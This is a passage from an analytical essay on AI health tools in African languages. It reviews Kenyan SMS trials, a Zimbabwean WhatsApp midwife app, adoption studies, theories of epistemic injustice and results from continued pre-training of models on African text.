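The sixth score measured whether women sought care for danger signs such as heavy bleeding. PROMPTS had no statistically significant effect on it, although the confidence interval (−0.01 to 0.08) does not rule out a benefit about as large as the others. This score was probably the most important of the six, since delays in seeking care contribute to almost a third of Kenya's roughly 6,000 maternal deaths a year, according to NPR.

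The women reported these outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to detect effects on illness or death. Some of the researchers work for Jacaranda. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (Jones, Kimenju and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier trial of a forerunner of PROMPTS, also run mainly by Jacaranda staff. In that trial, messages after birth increased both care-seeking and the use of family planning.

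These trials provide little evidence of how well today's language models work in Swahili. Vatsa and colleagues' trial ended in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It tested reminders, scheduled advice and the question service as one package, so the reminders alone could account for the benefit. Women chose to receive messages in English or Swahili, and 95% could read at least one of the two easily. The researchers randomised facilities rather than languages, so a difference between Swahili and English users could come from differences between the women who chose each language.

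Outside experts quoted by NPR worry about urgent messages that the software treats as routine. The 7% figure counts only flagged messages, so it does not measure how many emergencies the software missed. To estimate that number, nurses would have to read a random sample of the unflagged messages in each language. A system could easily miss more emergencies in Sheng or Hausa than in English without any change in the overall percentage flagged.

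### A midwife app in Zimbabwe

DawaMom answers questions about pregnancy over WhatsApp in Zimbabwe. The Zambia-based start-up DawaHealth developed it in 2024. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, describes how the company adapted DawaMom to local languages.

More than 25 health workers translated and checked medical material in Shona, Ndebele and Tonga. When a woman asks a question, the software searches this collection for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model facts it may never have learned in Shona. The answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong passage or the model misinterprets what it is given.

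Many Zimbabweans mix English and Shona in the same sentence, so the company also worked with over 30 women to collect examples of mixed speech. DawaMom can reply aloud in a Shona accent, which could make it usable for women who have trouble reading.

The company says the app has had more than 20,000 users, but that figure does not measure whether the answers were right or changed what anyone did. One user told the reporter that using it felt like talking to a real midwife. That resemblance could attract more women to the app but also make them more likely to believe its mistakes.

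### Which languages the health tools cover

PROMPTS and DawaMom are unusual because they work in African languages on a large scale. *Natural Language Processing Technologies for Public Health in Africa* (Hu, Oppong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 academic studies published between 2013 and October 2024. The technologies studied included chatbots, tools that monitor opinions about health on social media, and a few systems for translation or for detecting outbreaks. The table shows how many of the studies covered each of several widely used languages.

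| Language | Studies |
|---|---|
| English | 40 |
| Arabic | 8 |
| Swahili | 7 |
| French | 4 |
| Zulu | 4 |
| Amharic | 3 |
| Hausa | 3 |
| Igbo | 2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1 |
| Yoruba | 1 |

The studies covered 59 languages, but only about two dozen are African, and more than half, including Hindi and Japanese, are from other continents. A tool counted as covering a language even if it covered dozens of others, and the count does not measure how well the tool worked in any of them.

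Of the 50 studies that presented a new tool, 44 described prototypes. The one tool in full use was a Facebook Messenger chatbot that answered people's worries about vaccines in Kenya and Nigeria. These figures understate the use of such tools, because companies and charities often launch services without publishing academic papers. PROMPTS alone had enrolled more than 750,000 women by November 2021. Hu and colleagues searched separately for commercial and charity projects and found eight, most of them in English and a few widely spoken African languages such as Hausa, Swahili and Zulu.

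All but one of the 54 studies used text, and only four used sound or images, so few of the tools would help someone who cannot read.

### Trials of understanding, behaviour and health

Eight of the 54 studies tried to measure an effect on health, and two found a benefit. In one, an automated programme improved the mood of mothers in Kenya. In the other, the vaccine chatbot made people more willing to be vaccinated, but the study did not show that more of them were vaccinated.

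Only three of the studies were about machine translation, and neither of the two that found a benefit tested translated instructions. The review therefore contains no evidence that giving African patients machine-translated instructions improves their health. The Kenyan trials don't provide it either, because they compared women who were offered messages with women who were not.

A randomized trial could test directly and fairly cheaply whether the errors found by translation metrics affect what patients understand and do. Researchers would randomly assign patients to receive the same medicine instructions in English, in a professional Hausa translation or in a machine translation into Hausa. They would then ask each patient to explain how much to take and when to return to the clinic, and count the remaining tablets a week later. The trial would also show whether people who read little English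 are better served by a flawed Hausa leaflet than by a perfect English one.

### What users in Kenya and Nigeria report

Chatbot users often have to work around the systems' faults. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase to mean the extra effort users make when a system does not suit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information. They surveyed 411 AI chatbot users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, and were able to sort the problems that 385 of them reported into four groups.

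| Type of problem | Examples | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Misunderstands accent or language, lacks cultural awareness | 51.9% |
| Infrastructural | Needs a stronger signal, loads slowly | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | Gives wrong answers, does not list sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | Hard to write a prompt that works | 14.0% |

The first group includes people who found the chatbot biased, rude or judgmental, as well as people who had language problems. The closest figure to a rate of language problems is the 29.0% who said the chatbot misunderstood their accent or language.

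The paper also reports that all 385 people had at least one problem, but this follows from the scoring, because the team left out 26 people whose only answer was a privacy concern or "other". The team asked people what "challenges and/or concerns" they had, which invites them to name something, and didn't ask how serious the problem was.

About 85% of those surveyed said they compared chatbots' answers with another source, usually Google. The rate was 91.5% among people who complained about unreliable answers and 80.8% among the rest. People with poor connections seemed to check slightly less often, perhaps because checking also needs data, but that difference could be due to chance.

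The results probably understate the difficulties of ordinary patients. Oyemike and colleagues recruited people through social media and professional networks, and offered the survey only in English and French. Someone who speaks only Hausa could not have answered it, and would also find far less online to check a chatbot's answer against. About 95% of the respondents were under 35, 85% had been to college or university, and 79% used AI every day. The survey was also not about health.

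### What language people use with chatbots

Records of chatbot conversations suggest that many Africans avoid the technology's weaker performance in African languages by using English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The study sampled up to 250 regular users from each country or territory.

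In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally smaller. African languages hardly appeared. Worldwide, people rarely used a language in which models scored below about 65 on a translated exam, and models averaged 41.3 on that exam across its five African languages.

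Poor performance may have discouraged people from using African languages with Copilot, but there are other explanations. The first Africans to use Copilot regularly were probably better educated than their neighbours and more used to writing in English. In most countries schoolwork was the main use, and many African schools teach in English. The researchers may also have missed some conversations in African languages, because they detected languages with GlotLID, which is less reliable on informal text.

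Health does not seem to have been a major use. For fewer than 10% of users, the main use was personal care, which includes health, or household tasks. Others may still have asked an occasional medical question.

Language models have improved greatly in Swahili and Yoruba since 2024. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of better models as a natural experiment. If a model improved in Swahili but not in English, and people soon began using it more in Swahili, that would be good evidence that poor quality had held them back.

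### Adoption of AI in different countries

Language may also affect whether people use AI at all. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimate that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where the main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Countries in the first group also tend to be poorer and less connected, so the team at Microsoft tried to separate the effect of language:

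1. They classed languages as high-, mid- or low-resource, mainly by how much text each has in FineWeb2, and labelled each country by its dominant language.
2. They took Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people using AI in 147 countries and economies.
3. They gave more weight to countries with better-resourced languages if they resembled the low-resource group in income per head, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population.
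4. They used a statistical model to estimate how many people in the low-resource group would use AI if their country had a better-resourced language but was otherwise the same.

Estimated use was 12.1%, compared with actual use of 10.0% in this analysis. Differences in wealth, access and age therefore account for about four-fifths of the original gap of 11.4 percentage points, leaving 2.1 points. The paper's figure of about 20% lower use because of language comes from dividing 2.1 by 10.0, but a fall from 12.1% to 10.0% is about 17%.

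Even this smaller effect is uncertain. Four methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and two of the confidence intervals just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group contained only as much information as about 21 countries. The adjustment also left out literacy and schooling, which affect who can use a chatbot. The paper's conclusion that language is an independent barrier is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests.

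Labelling each country by one language also leads to errors in Africa. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Benin and Cameroon all count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language there, although many of their people don't speak it well. Ivory Coast, where French is also official, counts as low-resource. Such errors would probably make the effect of language look smaller than it is, and the team found similar or larger effects when it classified countries in other ways.

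Internet access matters a great deal. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) reports Microsoft's estimates that 12% of Zambia's population uses AI, compared with 34% of Zambians who are online. Most Zambians speak low-resource languages such as Bemba and Nyanja at home, but those with internet access are more likely to know English as well. People who are offline and know only Bemba may need both an internet connection and better Bemba models before AI is of much use to them.

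### What to compare an answer with

In the Rwandan study, the models' answers in Kinyarwanda were worse than their answers in English but better than those of local clinicians. The study did not test the case where a health worker gets no answer at all.

Comparing a service with its English version shows whether speakers of different languages get the same quality from the same product. Oyemike and colleagues argue for also asking who does the work of making a system usable. If a Kenyan has to rephrase a question three times to get the answer that an American gets at once, a test that scores only the final answer will miss the difference. But comparison with the English version can't show whether a service is good enough, and that version isn't a real alternative for a woman who can't read English.

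Rutunda and colleagues compare the models with local clinicians, which is more useful to a health ministry deciding who should answer questions. One objection is that the result depends on how good the clinicians are and the conditions they work in. A GP typing a brief reply to a stranger's question cannot examine the patient, as they could in a clinic. If local care is poor, a mediocre model could also look acceptable, even though training more nurses might help patients more.

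Supporters of services like PROMPTS often have the third comparison in mind. Jacaranda's director of technology, Jay Patel, told NPR that a woman in rural Kenya who starts bleeding at two in the morning "can't just Google it". But a wrong answer can be worse than none if it persuades someone to stay at home.

Suppose 100 women have a danger sign. A service correctly tells 90 of them to go to hospital but wrongly reassures the other 10, who all stay at home. Of the women who are told to go but would otherwise have stayed at home, half follow the advice. If 40 of the 100 women would have gone without the service, 63 now go. If 95 would have gone anyway, only about 88 do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same service could save lives in a district where few women would otherwise go to hospital and lead to deaths in one where most already would.

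A ministry deciding whether to launch a Hausa service needs to compare it with what patients do now, which will differ between a city and a remote village. Judging whether the company behind the service is treating Hausa speakers fairly still requires a comparison with its English service, because the Hausa service can be worth launching and still be worse than the English one.

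## The argument that the gap is an epistemic injustice

Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that the gap is an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, in giving, interpreting or receiving knowledge. This claim goes beyond unequal service, since Hausa speakers can get worse service than English speakers without anyone having wronged them. The term covers three different wrongs, which arguments about language technology often conflate.

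### Three kinds of epistemic injustice

Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Fricker (2007) discusses it in *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of the book that popularized the term "epistemic injustice". In her example, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, although his lawyer has shown that he could not have caused the victim's injuries. The jurors can't bring themselves to believe him over a white girl. An accent can have a milder effect of the same kind. Fricker says listeners seldom reject an obvious truth because of how someone talks, but they may trust the speaker a little less, which is sometimes enough to stop them believing something true.

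A nurse who thinks village women exaggerate might send home a woman who reports heavy bleeding. Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue in *Epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2014) that ill people are especially vulnerable to epistemic injustice because others presume they are confused or overemotional.

Prejudice is essential to Fricker's definition. She imagines a philosopher who looks a man up online, takes him for a medical doctor and gives little weight to his views on ethics. The man is an ethicist who works in a medical department. He gets less credibility than he deserves, but Fricker counts this as a mistake rather than an injustice, even if the search was careless.

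Hermeneutical injustice is disadvantage caused by a lack of shared concepts for understanding one's experience. Fricker (2008), in *Forum on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice*, attributes this lack to powerlessness, because some groups have had little say in forming the concepts that everyone uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of postnatal depression before doctors recognised it as an illness. A new mother who had it could not explain what was wrong. Her husband and doctor also lacked the concept, but only she was disadvantaged by not having it.

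No individual has to be at fault in such a case. Fricker compares it to a country with free healthcare but no free dentistry, where the gap is the same for everyone but harms only those who can't afford a dentist.

Distributive epistemic injustice is an unfair distribution of knowledge, information or the means of getting them. Fricker set it aside in her book because, in words McGlynn quotes in *Epistemic Injustice*, "there is nothing very distinctively epistemic about it". On that view, an unfair share of schooling or information is like an unfair share of housing. David Coady disagreed in *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010), and Fricker later accepted that unfair distribution is a form of epistemic injustice.

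Suppose a health ministry publishes its advice on malaria in pregnancy only in English, and women who read only Hausa never learn of it. Nobody has disbelieved these women, and Hausa has words for fever and pregnancy. Whether their missing the advice is unjust depends on what a fair share of health information would be. Irzık and Kurtulmuş point out in *Distributive Epistemic Justice in Science* that Coady left the question of fair shares open.

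### Language barriers in clinics

People can commit testimonial injustice over language without any software. Yael Peled argues in *Language barriers and epistemic injustice in healthcare settings* (2018) that health workers may misjudge patients' intelligence, credibility and rationality because of the language they speak and how they speak it. Symons's *Overcoming language barriers and linguistic prejudice in medicine* gives two of Peled's examples. A doctor may think less of what a patient says because of an accent associated with little schooling. Patients may also struggle to fit an illness into English categories. Russian, for instance, does not distinguish "pain" from "ache".

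Peled's remedy is epistemic humility, meaning that health workers should recognise how much language limits their understanding of a patient. They could begin by greeting each patient in the patient's own language and trying to pronounce their name correctly. These steps cost almost nothing, but a doctor who doesn't share a mother's language still needs an interpreter to understand her. Needle-Suarez (2025), in *Epistemic Justice and the Structural Silencing of Linguistically Diverse Parents*, puts more of the blame on institutions. In children's hospitals, time pressure and too little spending on interpreters can turn a language barrier into "epistemic silencing" of parents.

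Peled focuses largely on migrants and linguistic minorities. In much of Africa, however, most patients don't speak the language of medicine, and their doctors often grew up speaking the same language they did. Prejudice against an accent or a village dialect can still occur, but the shortage of medical words and written advice in local languages may matter more.

Some researchers say that software itself commits testimonial injustice. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), a study of Bengali, applies the term to language models that give lower scores to sentences written in the style of a particular group. Khanna and Li apply it to models that mistranslate or fail to recognise what people say in less powerful languages.

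This stretches the concept too far. A model assigns a low probability to a Hausa sentence because its training data contained little Hausa, not because it has judged the speaker to be a liar or a fool. By Fricker's test, that is closer to the mistaken web search than to the jury in Alabama.

Software can still lead a person to commit the injustice. If a speech recogniser turns a rural woman's clear account of her symptoms into a muddled transcript, a doctor who already thinks rural women are confused may take the transcript as proof.

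### Systems built around the concepts of other languages

*Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (2024) defines language modelling bias as uneven performance between languages under similar test conditions. Bella, Helm and colleagues blame research methods as well as technology, because developers often disregard speakers' needs. The team also argues that systems designed around English carry English concepts into other languages.

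Swahili has one word for raw rice (*mchele*) and another for cooked rice (*wali*). A system that treats both as "rice" can produce a Swahili sentence describing raw rice as tasty. Mistranslating a time could hurt a patient. Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so *saa mbili* in the morning, literally "hour two", is eight o'clock. A system that translated the phrase word for word would shift the time of a dose of medicine by six hours.

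The team calls the result hermeneutical injustice, because people have to simplify what they mean to suit the system. The team distinguishes this injustice from the distribution of knowledge, which new multilingual systems may well improve.

The label fits only partly. Women with postnatal depression once had no concept for what they felt, but Swahili speakers already have a concept of Swahili time, which the system handles badly. *Epistemic Injustice and Scientific Knowledge Distribution* describes a closer fit, the philosopher Kristie Dotson's "contributory injustice", in which a listener wilfully ignores the concepts a speaker is using. But a designer who has never heard of Swahili time isn't ignoring it wilfully.

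Medical vocabulary is a better candidate for hermeneutical injustice. Some African languages may have no widely understood word for a particular mental illness. One reason could be that medical schools teach in English or French, so people who speak neither have had no part in naming illnesses. A patient who can't describe her condition for that reason would be in much the same position as the new mother with postnatal depression. Having no word for an enzyme is different, because people don't need that word to understand their own experiences.

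Unequal information gets more direct treatment from Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. They describe four ways in which systems that generate text or images can contribute to epistemic injustice:

- **Amplified testimonial injustice:** a system repeats claims from its training data that discredit a group.
- **Manipulative testimonial injustice:** people use a system to fabricate such claims.
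- **Hermeneutical ignorance:** a system misrepresents lives outside the dominant culture. One image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors broad American smiles.
- **Hermeneutical access injustice:** a system gives people unequal access to information.

They put language gaps in the last category. Their example is a study that asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about deaths in particular airstrikes. For a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish fighters, its average death count was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, the count was lower in Hebrew than in Arabic.

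The model is old and the example isn't about health, but someone who asks in only one language can't notice such a difference. If a chatbot warns English speakers that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy but omits the warning in Hausa, a woman in Kano who asks only in Hausa has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Most of what Kay and colleagues describe is better called distributive injustice. They call it hermeneutical because it harms people as receivers of knowledge, but a death toll or a drug warning is information, not a concept for understanding one's experience.

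*Epistemic injustice in academic global health* (2021), by Himani Bhakuni and Seye Abimbola, is about research rather than software. It describes two wrongs, "credibility deficit" and "interpretive marginalisation", and traces both to structures that exclude people as producers and recipients of knowledge. It links them to a researcher's "pose", the position from which they write, and "gaze", the audience for whom they write. For example, a foreign team that studies malaria in Kano for readers in London may answer questions that nobody in Kano has asked, and even a perfect Hausa translation of the study would not change that.

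### The argument step by step

The case that the language gap is unjust can take this form:

1. People need health information to protect their lives.
2. Language technology supplies a growing share of that information.
3. The quality of the information depends on the user's language.
4. This dependence results from social choices, and people could have chosen differently at a reasonable cost.
5. Those who get the worse information are already disadvantaged.
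6. It is unjust when avoidable choices give disadvantaged people a worse chance of getting something they need to protect their lives.
7. The inequality is therefore unjust.

Premise 6 is moral, and the conclusion does not follow without it. The first five premises are empirical, although deciding what counts as a "reasonable" cost in premise 4 also takes a moral judgement.

Nobody seriously doubts premise 1, that people need health information, but having this information does not always change what they do. In the Kenyan trial of the text-message service PROMPTS, women learned more about labour but were not clearly more likely to seek care for danger signs.

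Premise 2, that technology supplies a growing share of this information, is currently the weakest empirical step. It is true of the women who use PROMPTS. But Microsoft estimates that only about a tenth of working-age people use AI in countries where the main language is low-resource, and most chatbot users do not use chatbots mainly for health. Many people who speak no English or French probably still rely on health workers, relatives and the radio. For them, the argument is a warning about services that their governments may soon adopt.

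Quality clearly depends on language in many systems (premise 3), but the size of the gap varies greatly. The small models that Gabriel and colleagues tested gave almost no useful medical answers in Hausa, while Anthropic's best model did almost as well on general exam questions in Yoruba as in English. The evidence therefore doesn't support an argument about "AI and African languages" in general.

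Whether people could have avoided the gap (premise 4) depends on the language. Irzık and Kurtulmuş hold that inequalities are not unjust when they result from "epistemic bad luck", by which they mean facts that are hard to discover and honest errors in research. The idea extends naturally to a language with 3,000 speakers, which would have little text online even under the fairest policy.

Governments chose which languages schools and offices would use, and researchers chose which to study, so bad luck is a poor explanation of the gap for a language as widely spoken as Hausa. Irzık and Kurtulmuş add that present difficulties may themselves result from past injustices, in which case they do not always excuse the gap.

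Premise 5, that the worst-served people are already disadvantaged, is true of most people who speak only a low-resource African language, but not of everyone who speaks one. A Nigerian doctor who speaks Hausa at home can ask a chatbot questions in English, but many of her patients can't.

### What a fair share would be

Irzık and Kurtulmuş defend the moral premise. They argue that if justice already gives society a reason to protect an interest, such as health, and knowledge would help to protect it, then justice also gives a reason to provide that knowledge. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. They compare not knowing how to protect one's health with having no access to healthcare, since both can harm a person.

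The standard in this argument is that people should have an equal opportunity to gain the knowledge they need, unless there are overriding reasons for inequality. This applies to producing knowledge as well as spreading it. If nobody has studied whether a local remedy is safe in pregnancy, better translation can't supply the answer.

Mudd and Bobadilla, in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, argue that everyone must have enough real opportunity to seek, understand and use information, rather than an equal amount. Public discussion should decide how much is enough. They look at what people can do with a resource rather than whether it exists. For example, a Hausa chatbot does little for a woman who can't read and has no phone signal.

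The two standards can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that the public sets the minimum at 85 correct answers in 100:

| Invented service | Correct answers in English | Correct answers in Hausa | Equal opportunity | Minimum of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 90 | Fails | Passes |
| B | 80 | 80 | Passes | Fails |

A health ministry should choose service A, because nobody in Kano gains when English speakers get worse advice. But the minimum standard also has a weakness, because it gives no reason to object if English speakers later get almost perfect advice while Hausa speakers stay just above 85. Mudd and Bobadilla accept that such a gap might be unjust under other principles of justice.

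On either standard, the seven-step argument can establish only distributive injustice, because it is about the quality of the information that people receive. The other two kinds need further evidence:

| The complaint | Further evidence needed | Kind of injustice |
|---|---|---|
| People get worse information because of their language | None, if the premises hold | Distributive |
| Others don't believe people because of their language | That prejudice lowers their credibility | Testimonial |
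| People lack concepts for their own illness | That exclusion from medicine or public life caused the lack | Hermeneutical |

Researchers could look for testimonial injustice by having doctors judge recordings of the same complaint in two accents. Medical exam questions in Swahili or Zulu can't reveal it. To look for hermeneutical injustice, researchers could ask patients to describe an illness in their own words, then check whether health workers and software understood them.

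### If no one is prejudiced

An engineer who has never heard of Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, can't be prejudiced against its speakers. The training program also adjusts a model in the same way whatever language the text is in. If injustice requires prejudice, then a model's poor performance in Tumbuka is a defect, not an injustice.

The objection succeeds against the claim that a language model's errors are themselves testimonial injustice, but not against the seven-step argument, which has no step about prejudice. Mudd and Bobadilla argue that people suffer an epistemic injustice when others unfairly leave them in ignorance or error about things that matter to them, even without prejudice. Hermeneutical injustice doesn't require a prejudiced individual either.

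Ignorance can also stop being an excuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Solomon, a boy from an isolated village who believes that women are poor at abstract thought. At first he is not to blame, because he has seen no evidence against this. If he goes to university, studies alongside brilliant women and still believes it, he is prejudiced.

Developers who assume that their system works in Hausa may at first be making an innocent mistake. Once they have seen it fail repeated tests, they no longer have that excuse. If they keep advertising Hausa support, they are morally at fault, though the fault may be indifference or dishonesty rather than prejudice.

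### What companies owe

A company might owe its customers what it promised them but owe nothing to people it never offered to serve, just as a novelist who writes only in English does no wrong to people who read only Hausa. A duty to serve all languages equally could also backfire, since the cheapest way for a company to comply is to withdraw its Hausa version.

Even if the inequality is unjust, the question of who must correct it remains open. Much of the duty may fall on governments, which run schools and health services and have obligations to all their citizens. When a ministry makes a chatbot part of its health service, it takes on a duty to the people whose language the chatbot handles badly. It can meet that duty by paying to improve the chatbot in their language or by keeping nurses available to them.

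Irzık and Kurtulmuş go further and apply principles of justice to search engines, as well as to schools, libraries and the media. People now use chatbots for some of the same purposes. However, their theory is about the institutions of a single society, and a company in California and a farmer in Niger do not obviously belong to the same society. Applying the theory to them would require a theory of global justice. Mudd and Bobadilla's minimum is easier to extend across borders, because they intend it for all individuals and pay particular attention to developing countries.

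Similarly, saying that everyone has a right to health information does not by itself establish a claim against any particular company. In *Epistemic rights violations and epistemic injustice*, McGlynn (2023) discusses the philosopher Lani Watson's book *The Right to Know* and stresses the need to specify both what a person has a right to and what duties others have as a result.

Companies have some narrower duties whether or not they owe equal service to speakers of every language. They should not claim to support a language in which their system is nearly useless, and they should warn users where they know medical answers are unreliable. These duties follow from ordinary honesty and care. Meeting them would prevent some of the harm, though it would not close the gap.

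### Teaching a common language instead

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011) that the spread of English as a shared second language is broadly good for justice, because it lets people from different countries discuss common problems and opens opportunities to those who learn it. He adds that native English speakers, who get these benefits without effort, should help pay for other people's learning.

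Van Parijs's view suggests an objection, though he was not writing about medical chatbots. A girl in Kano who learns good English can use the best models, read almost any medical website and apply for more jobs. A Hausa chatbot gives her far less, so English teachers might be a better use of a limited budget.

Teaching English may be the right answer for some children, but it doesn't help a pregnant woman who has a fever tonight. Governments in Africa have used English, French and Portuguese in schools for generations, and many adults still can't follow medical advice in those languages. The people schools have served worst would be the last to benefit from more schooling.

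The Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o argues in *Decolonising the Mind* (1986) that a language carries a culture as well as messages. He recalls that teachers in colonial Kenya beat pupils caught speaking Gikuyu, or made them wear a sign calling themselves stupid. Those pupils learned that speaking their own language marked them as ignorant, which is the kind of prejudice that leads to testimonial injustice. Learning English does not have to have this effect, but a policy of offering medical knowledge only in English could create the same prejudice in a milder way.

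A common language can also be an African one. Tanzania has taught in Swahili in its state primary schools since the late 1960s, although most Tanzanians grew up with another first language. Speakers of small languages, such as Konkomba in Ghana, may get a good service sooner in a larger language they already know than in their own. The objection is strongest for these small languages and much weaker for Hausa, which is already a common language for tens of millions of people.

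### Whether the wrong is epistemic

Even someone who accepts that the inequality is unjust might doubt that calling it "epistemic" adds anything. If the woman in Kano died for lack of advice, her death would be unfair in the same way as if she had died for lack of tablets. Fricker held roughly this view in 2007.

According to Irzık and Kurtulmuş, Coady replies that knowledge and education are not epistemic by accident. This shows that the name "epistemic injustice" is accurate, but not that it is useful. Two practical differences between knowledge and other goods make a better case for the name. People who lack tablets usually know it, whereas someone with a fluent but wrong answer may think she has what she needs. People also need knowledge to use other goods, since tablets can be useless or dangerous to someone who doesn't know the dose.

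Scarcity complicates the comparison. Fricker denied that credibility is a good to share out, because it is generally not in limited supply and listeners should give each speaker as much as the evidence supports. Sharing information doesn't use it up either. If Hausa speakers learn that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, English speakers know no less. But producing and spreading information takes translators, computers and research money, which are limited, so people have to decide how to share them.

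Believing one person can mean disbelieving another. Fricker herself calls Tom Robinson's trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird* a zero-sum contest, because the jury could not believe both him and his accuser. Something similar happens when a chatbot contradicts a village nurse. Kay and colleagues argue that when people trust an algorithm too much, they may give too little credence to the people it contradicts.

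In *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice*, Coady later challenged Fricker's original separation of distributive injustice from testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, which she came to call "discriminatory". He treats testimonial injustice as an unfair distribution of credibility, and hermeneutical injustice as unequal access to the making of shared meanings.

The argument about health information depends little on whether the gap is an epistemic injustice, because the gap could be unfair and cause deaths either way. The main risk of using the term is that it draws attention to respect and recognition when a patient's most urgent need is a correct answer.

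### What equal accuracy would leave in place

If a model answered medical questions as accurately in Hausa as in English and were available to everyone, the complaint about unequal information would disappear. Some supporters of the argument would say the injustice had ended, while others would say that only the most measurable part of it had ended.

A model that scores well could still lack some concepts, because the score covers only the questions somebody chose to ask. A test translated from American exams would not show whether the model understood how people in Kano describe their illnesses. Even in tests of local medicine, such as the one on herbal remedies, researchers decide which answers count as correct. Helm's team warns that extending existing systems to more languages can provide more information while still silencing the people who speak those languages, because outsiders define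 the problems and design the solutions.

In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu urged African philosophers to think problems through in their own languages to see whether the problems still made sense. He did not assume that the African concept would always be better. Doctors and patients could test translated health advice the same way, keeping a foreign concept where it helps and replacing it where it confuses people.

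Outside control is harder to classify. A farmer in Ohio has no more say than the woman in Kano over how a company trains its model, so lack of control alone can't make the woman a victim of epistemic injustice. She becomes one when her language or country is the reason nobody consults her, while developers routinely test their systems on people like the farmer.

A patient's dependence on a company for health information in her language may be a wrong in itself. In *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?*, Fricker connects epistemic injustice with political freedom through the idea of non-domination. On this view, people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. A company that could end its Hausa service whenever it liked would have this power over patients who relied on the service, even if its answers were accurate.

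English speakers depend on the same companies, but they could switch to a competitor within minutes. A clinic in Kano might find no other good service in Hausa unless people there controlled enough recordings and text to build one.

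## Attempts to narrow the gap and who controls them

A clinic in Kano that wanted its own Hausa service could train an existing model on more Hausa, or translate each patient's question into English first. To serve patients who don't type, it would also need recordings of Hausa speech and permission to use them. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, and the sharpest dispute is over permission to use the recordings.

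### Further training on African text

Continued pre-training takes a finished model and trains it further on new text, with the same next-piece prediction as before. This costs far less than starting again, because the model keeps most of what it knew. The *AfriqueLLM* team did this with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, using about 25 billion tokens:

1. They collected web text in the 20 African languages that have the most of it. They capped the larger languages at about a billion tokens each and repeated the smaller ones, so a model read its 258 million tokens of Yoruba four times.
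2. They added a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, to stop the models forgetting those languages.
3. They added about a billion tokens of computer code and a billion of mathematics.
4. They had GPT-4.1 translate English web pages on ten subjects, including health, and mathematics problems with worked solutions. This came to 324 million tokens.
5. In some runs they also added 456 million tokens of sentence pairs from the No Language Left Behind project.

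The table shows how the mixture affected Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) in the African languages.

| Added text | Translation | Mathematics | Exam questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Web text only | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Web text, code, mathematics, sentence pairs | 65.9 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| Web text, code, mathematics, GPT-4.1 translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
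| All of these | 65.8 | 29.6 | 48.3 | 43.3 |

Web text alone greatly improved translation but slightly lowered the scores for mathematics and exam questions. Adding the other training data reversed that loss. Some of the rise in mathematics scores may come from practice, since the GPT-4.1 translations included mathematics problems. The version of Gemma 3 that Google had trained to follow instructions scored higher still, at 36.5. The team did not train its own models this way, so a clinic would have to do so before patients could use them.

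The gains varied widely between models. These are averages over seven tests in the African languages, with the change in English alongside.

| Model | African languages, before | African languages, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
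| Qwen 3 (8B) | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Qwen 3, which had little official support for African languages, gained the most. The 14-billion-parameter version overtook an unadapted Gemma 3 of nearly twice its size (60.7), and the 8-billion version's score in Hausa rose from 24.6 to 61.7. The team concludes that a model's general ability matters more than how many languages it already covers. The team also claims that its best Qwen model translates better than the largest NLLB model, but the paper's tables give 63.8 for Qwen and 65.7 for NLLB.

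After adaptation, Gemma 3 (12B)'s translation score rose by 21 points, but its score on a knowledge exam rose by less than one. A clinic that adapted the model this way would get better Hausa, but the medical answers would probably be no more accurate.

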